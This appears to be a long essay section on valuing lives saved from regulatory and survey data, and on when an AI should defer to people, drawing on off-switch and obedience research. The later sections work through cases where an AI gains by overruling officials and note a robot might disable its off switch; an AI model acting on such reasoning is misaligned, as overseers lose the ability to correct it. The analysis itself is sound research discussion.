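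Safety surveys have a related problem. Jones-Lee and Spackman (2013), in *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation*, describe a 1982 British survey that asked 1,103 people what they would pay for a safer coach journey and a safer car. Leaving aside answers of zero, more than a third offered the same amount for a small risk reduction as for a larger one, on both questions. Someone who would pay £40 to cut a risk by 2 in 100,000, and also £40 to cut it by 5 in 100,000, values a statistical life at £2 million in one answer and £800,000 in the other. The survey's average values for the car question were also higher for the smaller reduction, at £2.21 million compared with £1.21 million for the larger.

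In a later British survey, the average compensation people wanted for suffering a road injury was about six times what they would pay to avoid it. Some of this gap may be reasonable, because income limits what people can pay but not what they can ask for. Their insensitivity to the size of the risk is harder to defend, because anyone who understood the numbers would pay more for a reduction two and a half times as large, unless they could not afford to.

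### Chosen and imposed risks

People put up with far more danger from skiing than they would from food preservatives. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure this difference from records of accidental deaths and estimates of economic benefit. As Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein explain in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, he assumed that society had found by trial and error a nearly optimal balance between risks and benefits, so existing risks would show which risks people accept. He concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones with the same benefit, and that the acceptable risk grows roughly as the cube of the benefit.

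Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, refitted Starr's data and got different curves. Voluntary risk rose with the 1.8th power of the benefit, and involuntary risk with about the sixth power. Curves with such different slopes cross, so the ratio between them depends on the level of benefit at which it is measured, and past the crossing point people seem to accept more involuntary than voluntary risk. The involuntary curve had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had no benefit figure for natural hazards and placed that point arbitrarily. He estimated electricity's benefit at about $1,000 a year per person, but Otway and Cohen got no more than about $100 when they used the industry's output instead.

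Starr's figure for miners was fragile too, because it depended on how much of their pay he counted. He found the cubic relationship by comparing accident rates with total wages, but miners would earn something even in a perfectly safe mine. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour as pay for ordinary work, the remaining pay rose roughly linearly with risk.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues, including Slovic and Lichtenstein, replied to Starr in 1978 by asking 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and say how much risk would be acceptable. The participants considered most existing risks too high. The risks they perceived had little to do with the benefits, although the levels they called acceptable rose with the benefit. This undermines Starr's main assumption, because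 the participants were living with a balance of risk and benefit that they did not endorse.

The survey has the opposite weakness. Respondents can call a risk unacceptable without paying anything to reduce it, and 76 members of one organisation are not a cross-section of the public. But it gives reasons for the choices, which Starr's statistics could not. Familiarity, personal control, the potential for catastrophe, fairness and scientific knowledge seemed to matter as well as voluntariness. Slovic and colleagues note that people tend to rate the same hazards as voluntary, controllable and well known. An AI that found people less tolerant of involuntary risks could therefore be picking up a dislike of unfamiliar ones.

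The EPA's decisions do not show such a premium. For both asbestos and pesticides, the agency implicitly valued preventing a cancer more highly in workers than in consumers, although workers have more choice about their exposure. Van Houtven and Cropper add that workers may already get higher wages for the danger, which makes the extra weight harder to justify. Still, most people would defend some distinction between a risk they chose and one that a factory imposed on them, so the distinction looks like a value, although 1,000 is not a reliable estimate of its size.

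### Dread and the size of an accident

Slovic and colleagues found that people's ratings of hazards mostly follow two broad dimensions: how much dread a hazard evokes and how well people think they understand it. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the more strictly people wanted it regulated. Experts' judgments of risk, by contrast, followed expected annual deaths.

Correcting the public's beliefs about the number of deaths would remove only part of the disagreement. When researchers asked lay people to estimate annual deaths, their answers were fairly close to the technical estimates. The difference appeared when researchers asked about "risk", which lay people took to include such things as threats to future generations. A developer should still always check for mistaken beliefs about deaths, because the same group's work on 41 causes of death found that people judge a cause as more frequent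 when examples come easily to mind.

Many analysts have assumed that one accident killing N people is worse than N accidents killing one person each. Some represent the harm to society as N^α, with α greater than 1. If α is 1.5, an accident that kills 100 people counts as much as 1,000 single deaths. Slovic and colleagues doubted that any such formula could work, because the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody immediately and still transformed the American nuclear industry. They suggested that people treat some accidents as information about future trouble. If they are right, part of the reaction is a belief about later risks. An AI that raised its estimate of those risks and also gave extra weight to large accidents would then count the same concern twice.

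British railways provide the best test of whether the public wants such a weight. In 1994 British Rail adopted two values for preventing a death. It used the road figure, then £715,330, for accidents in which passengers or workers had substantial control, such as falls from platforms. It used £2 million, 2.8 times as much, for accidents in which many people were at risk and had little or no control. It got this multiple from experienced decision-makers, who considered factors such as dread, lack of control and the potential for catastrophe.

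When researchers asked passengers, the premium on preventing deaths in large accidents mostly disappeared. Jones-Lee and Spackman report that London Underground ran 30 focus groups in 1994 with people who used both the Underground and cars. Of the 222 who answered, 67% disagreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one accident are worse than the same number in separate accidents. When asked to choose between safety schemes, 46% preferred to prevent deaths in small accidents, 23% preferred to prevent them in large ones, and 31% had no preference. Some participants doubted that money could do much to prevent large accidents, since each has its own unpredictable cause. The answers therefore reflect beliefs about effectiveness as well as how bad people think such deaths are.

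In a 1998 study of 130 people, only 20% thought the possibility of large accidents was a good reason to put rail safety before road safety. Covey, Robinson and colleagues later ran one survey face to face and another online (*Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety*, 2010). Neither produced a significantly higher value for preventing a death in an accident with several victims.

The comparison between Underground and road deaths also depended on how the researchers averaged the answers. They first averaged each person's ratio and concluded that preventing an Underground death was worth 1.51 times as much as preventing a road death. Simple averages of ratios are misleading because they can show a preference that the group doesn't have. Suppose half of a group values A at twice B, and the other half values B at twice A. The average ratio of A to B is (2 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25, and so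 is the average ratio of B to A, although the group as a whole favours neither. The researchers later switched to a method that gives each person's preferred option a score of 1 and the other option a fraction, and then divides the average scores. This gives a ratio of 1 in the example, and it reduced the Underground ratio to 1.16. A developer pooling the answers of many raters could likewise create or remove a premium by choosing a different averaging method.

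So British Rail's experts were wrong about the public, at least for transport accidents. A large accident can still do damage beyond the deaths themselves, such as public distress or the closure of an industry. Counting that damage separately makes more sense than assuming that each victim matters more in a large accident.

### Starting risk and the Russian roulette argument

The Russian roulette example shows how much a high starting risk can reasonably matter. Suppose a player has $600,000, values every dollar equally and gets no benefit from money after death. With five bullets in six chambers, the player can expect to enjoy $100,000 on average, a one-in-six chance of $600,000. Removing one bullet doubles the chance of survival, and the player would pay up to $300,000 for that:

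2/6 × ($600,000 − $300,000) = $100,000

With one bullet left, the player can expect $500,000 and would pay up to $100,000 to remove it:

1 × ($600,000 − $100,000) = $500,000

Each removal cuts the chance of death by one sixth, but the player makes no mistake in valuing the first three times as much.

However, this effect is tiny at the risks that regulators usually handle. For small reductions, the amount a person would pay per unit of risk removed is proportional to 1/(1 − p), where p is the starting risk. For a worker with a 1-in-100 chance of dying, that factor is 1.01, so the worker would pay about 1% more for the same reduction than someone in almost no danger. The effect is therefore too small to explain why the EPA valued preventing a cancer in a farm worker at more than 500 times the value for a consumer.

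A better defence is fairness. Many environmental laws reflect the idea that no one should have to bear a large risk from a single source, even if reducing that risk saves few lives overall. In Van Houtven and Cropper's data, the EPA never controlled a source of toxic air pollution unless the most exposed person's lifetime risk was above 1 in 10,000. People could defend such a limit after seeing its cost, but they would be making a claim about how to distribute risk, which the roulette player's reasoning does not support.

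Ordinary people seem to give starting risk much more weight than the formula or any plausible fairness rule would. Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues (2007), in *Valuation of health and safety benefits*, asked 78 people in four British cities to choose between increases in two risks to themselves. At first, participants saw only the starting risks, not the causes of death. They chose which risk should rise by, say, 10 in 50 million, then said how large that increase would have to be before they would switch to the other risk.

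Someone who wanted to minimise the chance of dying would switch when the two increases were about equal. Only 5 participants reasoned this way, while 53 used some version of a rule that makes the two total risks equal. In a practice question, the larger risk was 550 in 50 million and the smaller was about 20. One participant answered 530 and explained, "What I did was even them up." This participant would accept an increase of 530 in the smaller risk to avoid an increase of 10 in the larger.

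The participant accepts a far greater chance of dying and gains only evenness, which suggests an error. But the moderators had discussed how different strategies would affect the total risk of death, so participants had some chance to notice the greater risk. Perhaps they cared about evenness. More likely, balancing two numbers was the easiest way to produce an answer without any other information about the causes.

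Chilton and colleagues then named the causes and repeated the questions. To separate dread from starting risk, they divided the answers people gave when the causes were named by the answers they gave when they were not. With pedestrian accidents set at 1, their most robust method gave dread values of 3.54 for train accidents, 2.79 for fires in public places and 1.58 for car accidents. These figures are rough. Another method gave 2,036 for car accidents in one set of questions, which fell to 1.03 when the researchers removed a single extreme answer.

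Although people dread train accidents, the 1998 study found that they valued preventing a rail death only 0.83 times as much as preventing a road death. Chilton and colleagues attribute this to people knowing that train accidents are rare, which roughly cancels the effect of dread. They recommended using the road value for all the hazards they studied.

This is a problem for an AI that corrects errors one at a time. If it treated the attention to starting risk as a mistake and dread as a value, it would remove only the first. On these figures, it would then value preventing a train death about 2.2 times as much as preventing a car death (3.54 divided by 1.58), although the people it learned from valued them about equally. Before acting on a correction like this, a developer should show people the result and ask whether they accept it.

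### Identified victims

The tendency to spend more on people who can be identified may partly explain the EPA's higher value for workers, since an observer can link a worker's cancer to a particular chemical more easily than a consumer's. Van Houtven and Cropper point out that failing to protect workers is therefore more politically damaging for a regulator. If the EPA acted for this reason, its decisions reflect fear of blame, and an AI should not learn from them that workers' lives matter more.

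The charity experiments that Small, Loewenstein and Slovic published in 2007 come close to testing whether people defend the difference. The researchers taught some people that donors tend to give more to an identified victim than to statistical ones. Those people then gave less to the identified victim but no more to the statistical victims. If they had regarded the extra sympathy as a considered value, they would presumably have kept giving as before, and if they had thought statistical victims were neglected, they should have given them more.

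Some moral arguments also favor rescue, such as special duties to someone who is in danger now and asking for help. These apply much better to a trapped miner than to a group of workers with a slightly raised cancer risk. The evidence does not settle whether such differences are errors or values in general.

### Cancer and delay

A cancer death often follows long illness, so people might reasonably pay more to avoid it than to avoid a sudden death. When Chilton and colleagues asked people to choose safety priorities as citizens, serious pain or discomfort lasting three to five years before death was one of the most important factors. Because the outcomes differ, valuing the two deaths differently is easy to defend, and the dispute is about how large the difference should be.

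A 2014 survey by Viscusi, Huber and Bell put the value of preventing a cancer death about 21% above a typical value for sudden deaths. American agencies usually apply no such premium. LaPenta, Masatsugu and colleagues follow this practice by default in *Estimated Values of Avoiding Cancer Risks by Cancer Site and Population*, using the EPA's general value of $13.7 million in 2023 dollars. They let analysts enter another figure because economists still disagree about a premium.

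Delay lowers the value. For a typical cancer, LaPenta and colleagues estimate that a 46-year-old who avoids exposure today would otherwise have been diagnosed 21 years later on average. At a discount rate of 3%, that delay reduces $13.7 million to about $7.4 million, before counting the time between diagnosis and death. A cancer premium would have to be 86% to offset that reduction. For mesothelioma, a cancer closely associated with asbestos, they estimate an average delay of 43 years, which reduces the value to about $3.8 million.

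The EPA ignored the delay before death when it decided on asbestos, although one estimate cited by Van Houtven and Cropper puts half of the avoidable cancers between 2025 and 2054 and another 30% after that. Whether later deaths should count for less is a disputed value judgment, so the omission is not clearly an error. But a cancer premium cannot explain the agency's implied value of $49 million per case, because adding 21% to the $5 million that workers' wages implied at the time gives only about $6 million.

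### Age and blame

Researchers from three British universities asked people to choose which of two groups of deaths a safety measure should prevent. The groups differed in the number of deaths, the victims' ages, the length and severity of any illness, and who was most to blame. People chose first without knowing the cause of death and then with the cause named. They gave priority to victims under 40 and to victims who were not responsible for their own deaths.

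The preference for younger people is easy to defend, because they lose more years of life when they die. But the preference doesn't determine how much more an AI should spend on them. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew its policy of counting children's lives double partly because there was little evidence for that number. Favoring the young can also conflict with a principle many people hold just as firmly, that everyone's life has equal value.

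Blame explains much of the apparent preference for rail safety. The researchers described car drivers as mainly responsible for their own deaths and rail passengers as blameless, and people strongly favoured preventing the rail deaths. When the researchers used the fitted model to predict choices in which the car drivers were not to blame, preventing a rail death was worth only 1.16 times as much as preventing a car death. An AI that learned from the original answers that rail deaths matter more would miss the role of blame, and would undervalue preventing the deaths of drivers killed by someone else's carelessness.

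The choices show that people care about responsibility, but it doesn't follow that an AI should save careless people last. Michael Spackman, who wrote another part of the report, distinguishes people's views as citizens from their views as users of a service. He argues that voluntariness, control and the scale of an accident may matter to people when they judge policy but matter much less when they think about their own safety. Blame might work the same way. A driver may think that reckless drivers deserve less public money and still want good protection from their own mistakes. The choices don't show whether an AI should follow people's views as citizens or as users.

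### When law and politics set the price

British figures also show why a developer should look for constraints. Under a standard from a 1949 Court of Appeal ruling on a death in a coal mine, which regulators still follow, an employer must reduce a risk unless the cost is in "gross disproportion" to the benefit. For railways, the inspectorate's rule of thumb let costs reach 1 to 2 times the benefit for low individual risks, 3 times if wider social consequences were possible, and 3 to 10 times for high individual risks. A railway that spends £5 million to prevent one death may only be obeying this rule. Since 2003 road and rail have used the same value for preventing a death, but Jones-Lee and Spackman note that other factors still give rail safety higher priority in practice.

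The official value can be a political compromise. In the 1980s Britain's transport department asked one of its economists, M. Q. Dalvi, to recommend a figure. His review of the surveys pointed to about £890,000, but he recommended £500,000, mainly because a higher value would have shifted spending from faster journeys to safety too abruptly. The department adopted his figure in 1988. An AI that took £500,000 as the public's valuation would have learned the department's caution about changing its budget.

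### Comparing across categories and asking again

People may judge sensibly within one kind of case and still contradict themselves when they compare different kinds. Sunstein, Kahneman, Schkade and Ritov showed this in *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* (2002) by asking people to set punitive damages in two cases. In one, a child suffered burns because a company's pyjamas were not fire-resistant enough. In the other, a bank's dishonesty cost another bank $10 million. People awarded more to the bank that lost money when they saw one case at a time, but more to the child when they saw both.

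They found the same pattern in American law. A serious violation of worker-safety rules carried a fine of at most $7,000, while a violation of the Wild Bird Conservation Act could carry one of $25,000. Each limit looks reasonable beside other fines under the same law, but few people would defend the difference between them. Similar contradictions can arise in risk regulation because an agency that controls carcinogens compares one carcinogen with another, and a highway agency compares one car rule with another. Neither has to explain why cancer rules cost so much more per life saved than car rules.

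Seeing both cases helps people notice a contradiction, but their revised answer isn't necessarily right, because a comparison can draw attention to whatever feature is easiest to compare. Developers should therefore ask people for their reasons as well as a second choice. Group discussion may bring out reasons that individuals miss.

People sometimes give different answers to the same question, as they did in the kidney-allocation experiment by Keswani and colleagues. Participants were less consistent when four features favoured each patient than when seven favoured the same patient. Those who took longer to decide were also somewhat less consistent, so careless clicking alone does not explain the changes.

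The instability limits what an AI can learn. Of the 404 participants, 147 were relatively stable both in their answers and in the decision rules the researchers inferred from them, while 153 were unstable in both. Models trained on one person's choices made errors about 16 percentage points more often for the unstable group. For that group, the errors also increased with time in three of the four tests. People who settled into simpler rules may have worked out what mattered, or may have been tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to tell which from choices alone, even over several sessions.

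For choices about safety, a developer could repeat a question before trying to explain the answer. If a person pays more on Monday to prevent a cancer death than a road death, but reverses this on Thursday, the developer does not yet have a stable difference to classify as an error or a value.

### How much of the variation is bias

The economists Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi argue in *Risk within reason* that society overreacts to some risks and nearly ignores others. In their view, people give too much weight to improbable but memorable dangers, such as traces of carcinogens, and too little to voluntary risks such as driving and diet. They also expect extravagance when the people at risk do not pay for reducing it. (They count driving as voluntary, although Starr's curve for involuntary risks included motor vehicles. Even the basic classification is open to dispute.)

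Heinzerling and Ackerman take the opposite view, that a cost per life saved leaves out much of what people reasonably care about, including whether they consented to the risk. Spackman concludes in his review that cost-benefit analysis can never capture every important consideration, but that nothing of substance in the literature on social concerns makes it less useful for decisions about safety.

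The size of the effects helps to judge between these views. In the British studies, the features people cared about usually changed the value of preventing a death by a factor of less than four, and often by much less. Several features can apply at once, and three that each doubled the value would multiply it by eight. Such effects could justify one rule costing several times as much per life saved as another, but they are far too small to explain the 54-fold gap between the medians for cancer and safety rules in Morrall's table, or the 1,320-fold range across his final rules. Discounting, the wording of statutes, doubtful risk estimates and error must account for most of the rest.

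This comparison is limited because the British studies mainly concerned accidents and did not measure how strongly people object to a company poisoning their water. Some people would also refuse to put a price on such a wrong. But anyone who treats the whole range as a value should be able to find people who still defend it after seeing how many other deaths the same money could prevent.

| Feature | Evidence | Verdict |
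|---|---|---|
| Wording, or ignoring the size of a risk reduction | Preferences reverse with wording; over a third of people in a 1982 survey paid the same for different reductions (Jones-Lee and Spackman) | Error |
| Imposed rather than chosen risk | Surveys support a distinction, but the 1,000-fold figure depends on four data points (Otway and Cohen) | Value, of unknown size |
| Dread | It predicts demand for regulation (Slovic and colleagues) and was up to 3.5 times as high as for pedestrian accidents (Chilton and colleagues) | Undecided; check beliefs about the risk first |
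| Many deaths in one accident | Most people wanted no premium; later surveys found no significant one (Covey and colleagues) | Error if added to each death; count wider damage separately |
| Identified victims | Donors who learned of the difference gave less to identified victims and no more to others | Undecided |
| High starting risk | Rational at extreme risks, but about 1% at a risk of 1 in 100; most people equalised risks instead | Value at extreme risks or as a fairness limit; otherwise probably error |
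| Suffering from cancer | People give weight to long illness; one survey found a 21% premium | Value, probably modest |
| Delay before death | A 21-year delay nearly halves the value at a 3% discount rate (LaPenta and colleagues) | Undecided |
| Age | People favoured victims under 40 | Value, of unknown size |
| Blame | It accounts for most of the preference for preventing rail deaths over car deaths | Undecided; people care about it, but perhaps only when judging policy |

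## Deferring to people's present choices and instructions

An AI may have to act before people settle how to treat several of the differences between the prices they put on preventing a death. It could defer to people's present choices, which would mean helping the EPA ban one asbestos product at a cost of $500 million per cancer case prevented and leave another on the market when banning it would cost $43 million per case.

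The main reason to accept this is that the AI may be wrong about which differences are errors. In the British safety surveys, for example, an AI that corrected people's attention to starting risk but not their dread of train accidents would have been further from their valuations than one that left their choices alone.

People also have authority over risks to themselves. A patient can refuse an operation, and her doctor has to accept the refusal even if he is sure it is a mistake. This reason to defer doesn't depend on the patient being right, so becoming very good at predicting her interests would not give an AI the right to overrule her. It is a much weaker reason to defer to regulators, who mostly decide about risks to other people. Their authority comes from the law, which also limits it.

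Deference also keeps mistakes correctable, because an AI that follows current instructions changes its behavior when the instructions change. An AI that had settled on its own corrected version of people's values might treat their later objections as more errors. But changing a policy doesn't undo its earlier effects. Someone who breathed asbestos while an agency was deciding how to regulate it remains at risk after the agency changes its policy.

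### A small off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when an AI gains by letting a person overrule it. In their game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, a person either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot tries to maximise the person's utility but is unsure what that is. The action is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0. If π(U) is the chance that the person allows an action worth U, the robot's gain from waiting is

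Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E is the average over the robot's beliefs about U. The first term is what the robot expects from waiting, and the second is the better of acting at once and switching off.

Suppose an AI that plans a government's safety spending notices that officials pay more to prevent a cancer death than a road death. It could move some money from cancer to roads. If the difference is an error, the move is worth $10 million to the public. If it is a value, the move does $10 million of harm. The AI thinks there is a 60% chance that it is an error, so acting at once has an expected value of

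0.6 × $10 million − 0.4 × $10 million = $2 million

If the AI waits for an official who always decides correctly, the move goes ahead only when it is worthwhile:

0.6 × $10 million + 0.4 × $0 = $6 million

Waiting therefore gains $4 million. With such an official, the AI never loses by asking, and it gains whenever it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

Officials make mistakes, however. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who errs more often when less is at stake:

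π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

A higher β here means more errors, the opposite of its meaning in the usual formula for learning from choices. The table gives the gain from waiting, in millions of dollars, for the AI in the example and for one that is 90% sure the difference is an error.

| β ($ million) | Chance that the official decides correctly | Gain if the AI is 60% sure | Gain if the AI is 90% sure |
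|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 100% | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 88% | 2.8 | −0.2 |
| 10 | 73% | 1.3 | −1.7 |
| 20 | 62% | 0.2 | −2.8 |
| 40 | 56% | −0.4 | −3.4 |

In this example, the gain is $10 million times the difference between the official's chance of being right and the AI's confidence. An AI that is 60% sure would still wait for an official who is right 62% of the time, but one that is 90% sure would overrule an official who is right 88% of the time. Overruling a person is sometimes correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. But the calculation uses the AI's own confidence, so an AI that is wrongly 90% sure would stop deferring when it most needs correction.

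If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain becomes

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π′(U) is how fast the chance of approval rises as the action gets better, and C is the event that the person overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is larger when the robot is more uncertain and when the person's decisions depend more closely on the action's value. The second term is what the robot would lose if the switch were triggered at random.

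In simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from. Designers therefore can't solve the problem by making an AI as uncertain as possible. In the model, the person at the switch is the robot's only source of information about what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself. An AI that could read decades of regulatory records would have such sources.

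*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the problem as a game that starts with a random draw of the action's value, from probabilities that both players know. But no one can give an AI the true probability that a price difference is an error, so the 60% in the example would be a guess.

The later paper *Human Control* (2023) proves that if there is any chance that an AI will keep running after a person tells it to stop, then in some possible situations it does worse than shutting down, even if the person is vigilant. The proof uses the case of a person who suffers a sufficiently large harm whenever the AI disobeys. This worst-case result is compatible with the table, because an AI can gain on average by overruling people and still offer them no guarantee.

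### Learning when to disobey

In the off-switch game, the robot gets one chance to learn from the person. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a long series of orders. The value of each action is a weighted sum of its features, and only the person knows the weights. The robot estimates the weights from the orders so far and takes whichever action looks best, whether or not the person ordered it.

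A robot that has a correct model and makes the best use of the evidence provably does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. It does better unless the person never errs, because the person's random mistakes cancel out over many orders and the robot's estimate of what they want improves. When the person errs more often, the robot can eventually gain more by disobeying, but it takes longer to learn.

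These results hold only if the robot knows which features the person cares about. In simulations with 10 features and 10 possible actions, a robot that was missing features disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than one that always obeyed. An AI trained on cost-per-life tables is likely to disobey too often, because the tables leave out whether people consented to a risk. It would treat an order to spend more on reducing an imposed risk as a mistake.

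Such an AI would never follow certain orders. For example, three levels of pollution control might prevent 0, 1 and 2 deaths and cost nothing, $10 million and $20 million. If the AI assumes that the official puts one fixed price on each death, the middle level is never the single best choice. A price above $10 million favours the strictest level, and a price below it favours doing nothing. The official may have ordered the middle level because the budget could not cover the strictest one, but the AI would always overrule that order. Milli and colleagues proved more generally that a robot of this kind can follow an order only if some set of weights makes the ordered action the best option.

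They also proposed a check for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless. For each one, it estimates the person's values from that order alone and checks whether it would have followed the order based on that estimate. With the estimation method they recommend, a robot that has the right features should nearly always find that it would have. Frequent disagreement suggests that features are missing, so the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, robots with this check did better than robots without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

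But the simulated people erred at random. Real people repeatedly misjudge rare hazards in the same direction, so their errors would not cancel out. Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem supports this caution, because an AI cannot confirm that its model of people's mistakes is correct from their behaviour alone, however much of it the AI observes.

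### Choosing whom to follow

The designer of an AI that defers to people has to decide whose instructions count. The US limit on fine particles, or soot, shows why this choice matters. In 2024 the EPA cut the permitted annual average from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre and estimated that this would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths. Newsday reports that in November 2025, under a new administration, the agency told a court that its own rule was unlawful because it had skipped steps that Congress required. The D.C. Circuit refused to strike the rule down in June 2026. King (2026) reports in *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule* that the judges rejected the argument of industry groups and several states that the EPA had lacked the power to issue it.

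An AI that followed the agency would have reversed itself between 2024 and 2025, whereas one that followed the court would have kept the stricter limit. An AI that followed the legislature would have to interpret the Clean Air Act's requirement of "an adequate margin of safety", which is as much a policy judgment as a scientific one. An AI working for a power company would follow its user and look for the cheapest way to comply. Following the public would protect the AI from changes of administration, but the public has not issued an instruction, so the AI would have to infer one from surveys, whose results depend on their wording, or from rulemaking comments, many of which come from organised groups.

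These authorities also decide different questions. The D.C. Circuit ruled on whether the soot limit was lawful and did not set a price on preventing a death. A designer could therefore have an AI follow statutes and courts on which options are allowed, the agency on which of those to choose, and individual users on risks that fall only on themselves. This division matches the authority each already has, but it doesn't settle what the AI should do when the agency declines to give a value.

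### When the agency leaves the value blank

That happened in January 2026, when the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the deaths and illnesses avoided by cutting fine particles and ozone. It announced the change in its analysis of a rule on new gas turbines, which emit nitrogen oxides that help form both pollutants. An environmental engineer told ABC News that the agency had bypassed the public comment that normally comes before such a change.

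The EPA gave its reasons in its *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026), arguing that its earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision". Many of them multiplied each ton of pollution by a single national average, although the harm depends on the weather, local air chemistry and how many people live nearby. The agency also questioned whether it should count health gains in places that already meet national air standards. It will keep reporting emissions in tons, and will return to dollar values when it has enough confidence in the modelling. Its spokeswoman said that "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering" people's health.

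Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method of valuing health risks, told Newsday that the plan would have "a devastating impact on environmental regulations". He called a zero value for lives saved "unprecedented", and noted that these air rules prevent most of the deaths averted by recent EPA regulations.

Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* answers each of the agency's reasons. For decades the EPA had published ranges and sensitivity tests along with its best estimates. The national standards are policy choices, and people can still die from pollution at levels below them. The costs of a rule are also uncertain, but the turbine analysis gives them in dollars, with only a few lines on their uncertainty.

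The agency has a point about national averages, but that is a reason to publish a wider range. Leaving the value out makes the comparison harder, though the law probably allows it. Jeffrey Holmstead, who ran the EPA's air office under George W. Bush, told GBH that the agency must consider both costs and benefits but that no enforceable rule dictates how. Some of the agency's rules on hazardous pollutants already describe health benefits without pricing them. Richard Revesz, a law professor, warned in the same report that benefits without a dollar figure are easier to ignore. In the off-switch game, leaving the figure out would be like making the official more error-prone, so an AI would gain less by waiting for the official's decision.

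An AI that deferred to the agency's new practice would list the costs in dollars and the emissions in tons, then ask officials to weigh them. It would not calculate a net benefit. An AI that filled the blank with a zero would behave very differently, as the two main parts of the turbine rule show:

| Part of the rule | Effect on costs (3% discount rate) | Change in nitrogen oxides, 2027–2032 |
|---|---|---|
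| Stricter limits for some turbines | $19.4 million more | 1,752 tons less |
| Looser limits for large, efficient turbines | $53.2 million to $106.4 million less | 987 to 1,972 tons more |

If the AI valued health at zero, it would keep the looser limits and drop the stricter ones, saving another $19.4 million. The EPA adopted both, so its decision doesn't fit a value of zero unless the law left it no choice. The Clean Air Act requires limits that reflect the best system of reducing emissions, taking cost into account, so the stricter limits may show what Congress wanted more than what the agency wanted. The stricter limits cost about $11,000 per ton, counting only the reductions up to 2032. To convert that into a cost per death prevented, the AI would need to know how many deaths a ton causes, which the analysis does not give.

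The same confusion would do much more harm with the soot limit. In 2024 the EPA estimated that each dollar spent on it could bring as much as $77 in health benefits. If those benefits were counted as zero, the limit would look like a waste of money.

People make this mistake too. Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026) quotes a New York Times headline announcing that the EPA had valued human life at "Zero Dollars". The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026) says, more carefully, that the agency in effect decided to give these health benefits no monetary value in its analysis. If the missing value leads officials to approve weaker rules, the result may be close to what the headline implied. Utility Dive reports that the final turbine rule will cut nitrogen oxides by at most 296 tons a year by 2032, compared with 2,659 tons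 under the previous administration's proposal, but other differences between the administrations could explain that gap.

The rule is still in force. In December 2026 the EPA rejected nearly all of a petition from environmental groups to reconsider it (Headwaters Wire, *EPA denies one petition, partially denies another on turbine emission standards*, 2026). An AI that helps the agency today should record the value of these health benefits as unknown and say so whenever it compares options.

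### Following a user's attitude to risk

People can fill some gaps in an AI's information by telling it how much risk they will accept. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two people choosing between restaurants. Both would enjoy the first more than twice as much as the second, and both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the first. Nate takes the chance, while Kate books the second restaurant, where she is certain of a table. Besides their tastes and the odds, an AI would need information about their risk tolerances to choose a restaurant for each of them.

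Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to design such an assistant. A proxy agent copies its user's attitude to risk, much as a personal assistant follows a client's wishes. An off-the-shelf tool has an attitude to risk that its developer has fixed or tightly limited to get good results. A proxy seems right for choosing restaurants, but the case for a tool grows with the harm a reckless user could do to others.

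To copy an attitude, the AI has to measure it. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Alignment of AI Systems' Risk Attitudes, and Four Real-Life Examples*, uses a standard definition from economics. If U(x) is the utility of an amount x, the person's aversion to risk at x is

−U″(x) / U′(x)

that is, how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as the person gets richer. For the utility function U(x) = 1 − exp(−ax), this equals a at every x. The AI could offer a 50% chance of $100 or a certain sum, and raise the sum until the user takes it. Someone who is neutral about risk switches at $50. Switching at about $38 implies that a is 0.01 per dollar, and switching at about $28 implies 0.02.

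Clatterbuck and colleagues found that hypothetical choices do not predict real ones well, and that different methods of measuring risk attitudes give inconsistent results for the same people. A person's attitude to losing $100 may also reveal little about their attitude to dying. Paté-Cornell notes that people may treat different kinds of outcome differently, and deals with this by converting all outcomes to dollars. For medical decisions, the AI would then need to know how much the patient would pay for a lower risk of death, which is no easier to learn.

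When users haven't stated an attitude to risk, the AI needs a default, and whether that default is cautious depends on which risk it is meant to avoid. Paté-Cornell describes a patient whose mammogram and needle biopsy were negative apart from some fuzziness in the image. An AI system recommended a surgical test to rule out cancer. The patient weighed the chance of infection and a painful recovery, got a second opinion, and declined. She was still free of cancer 25 years later, though that doesn't prove she chose well, since a foolish gamble can succeed. The AI's default was cautious about missing a cancer, but the patient also cared about the risks of surgery.

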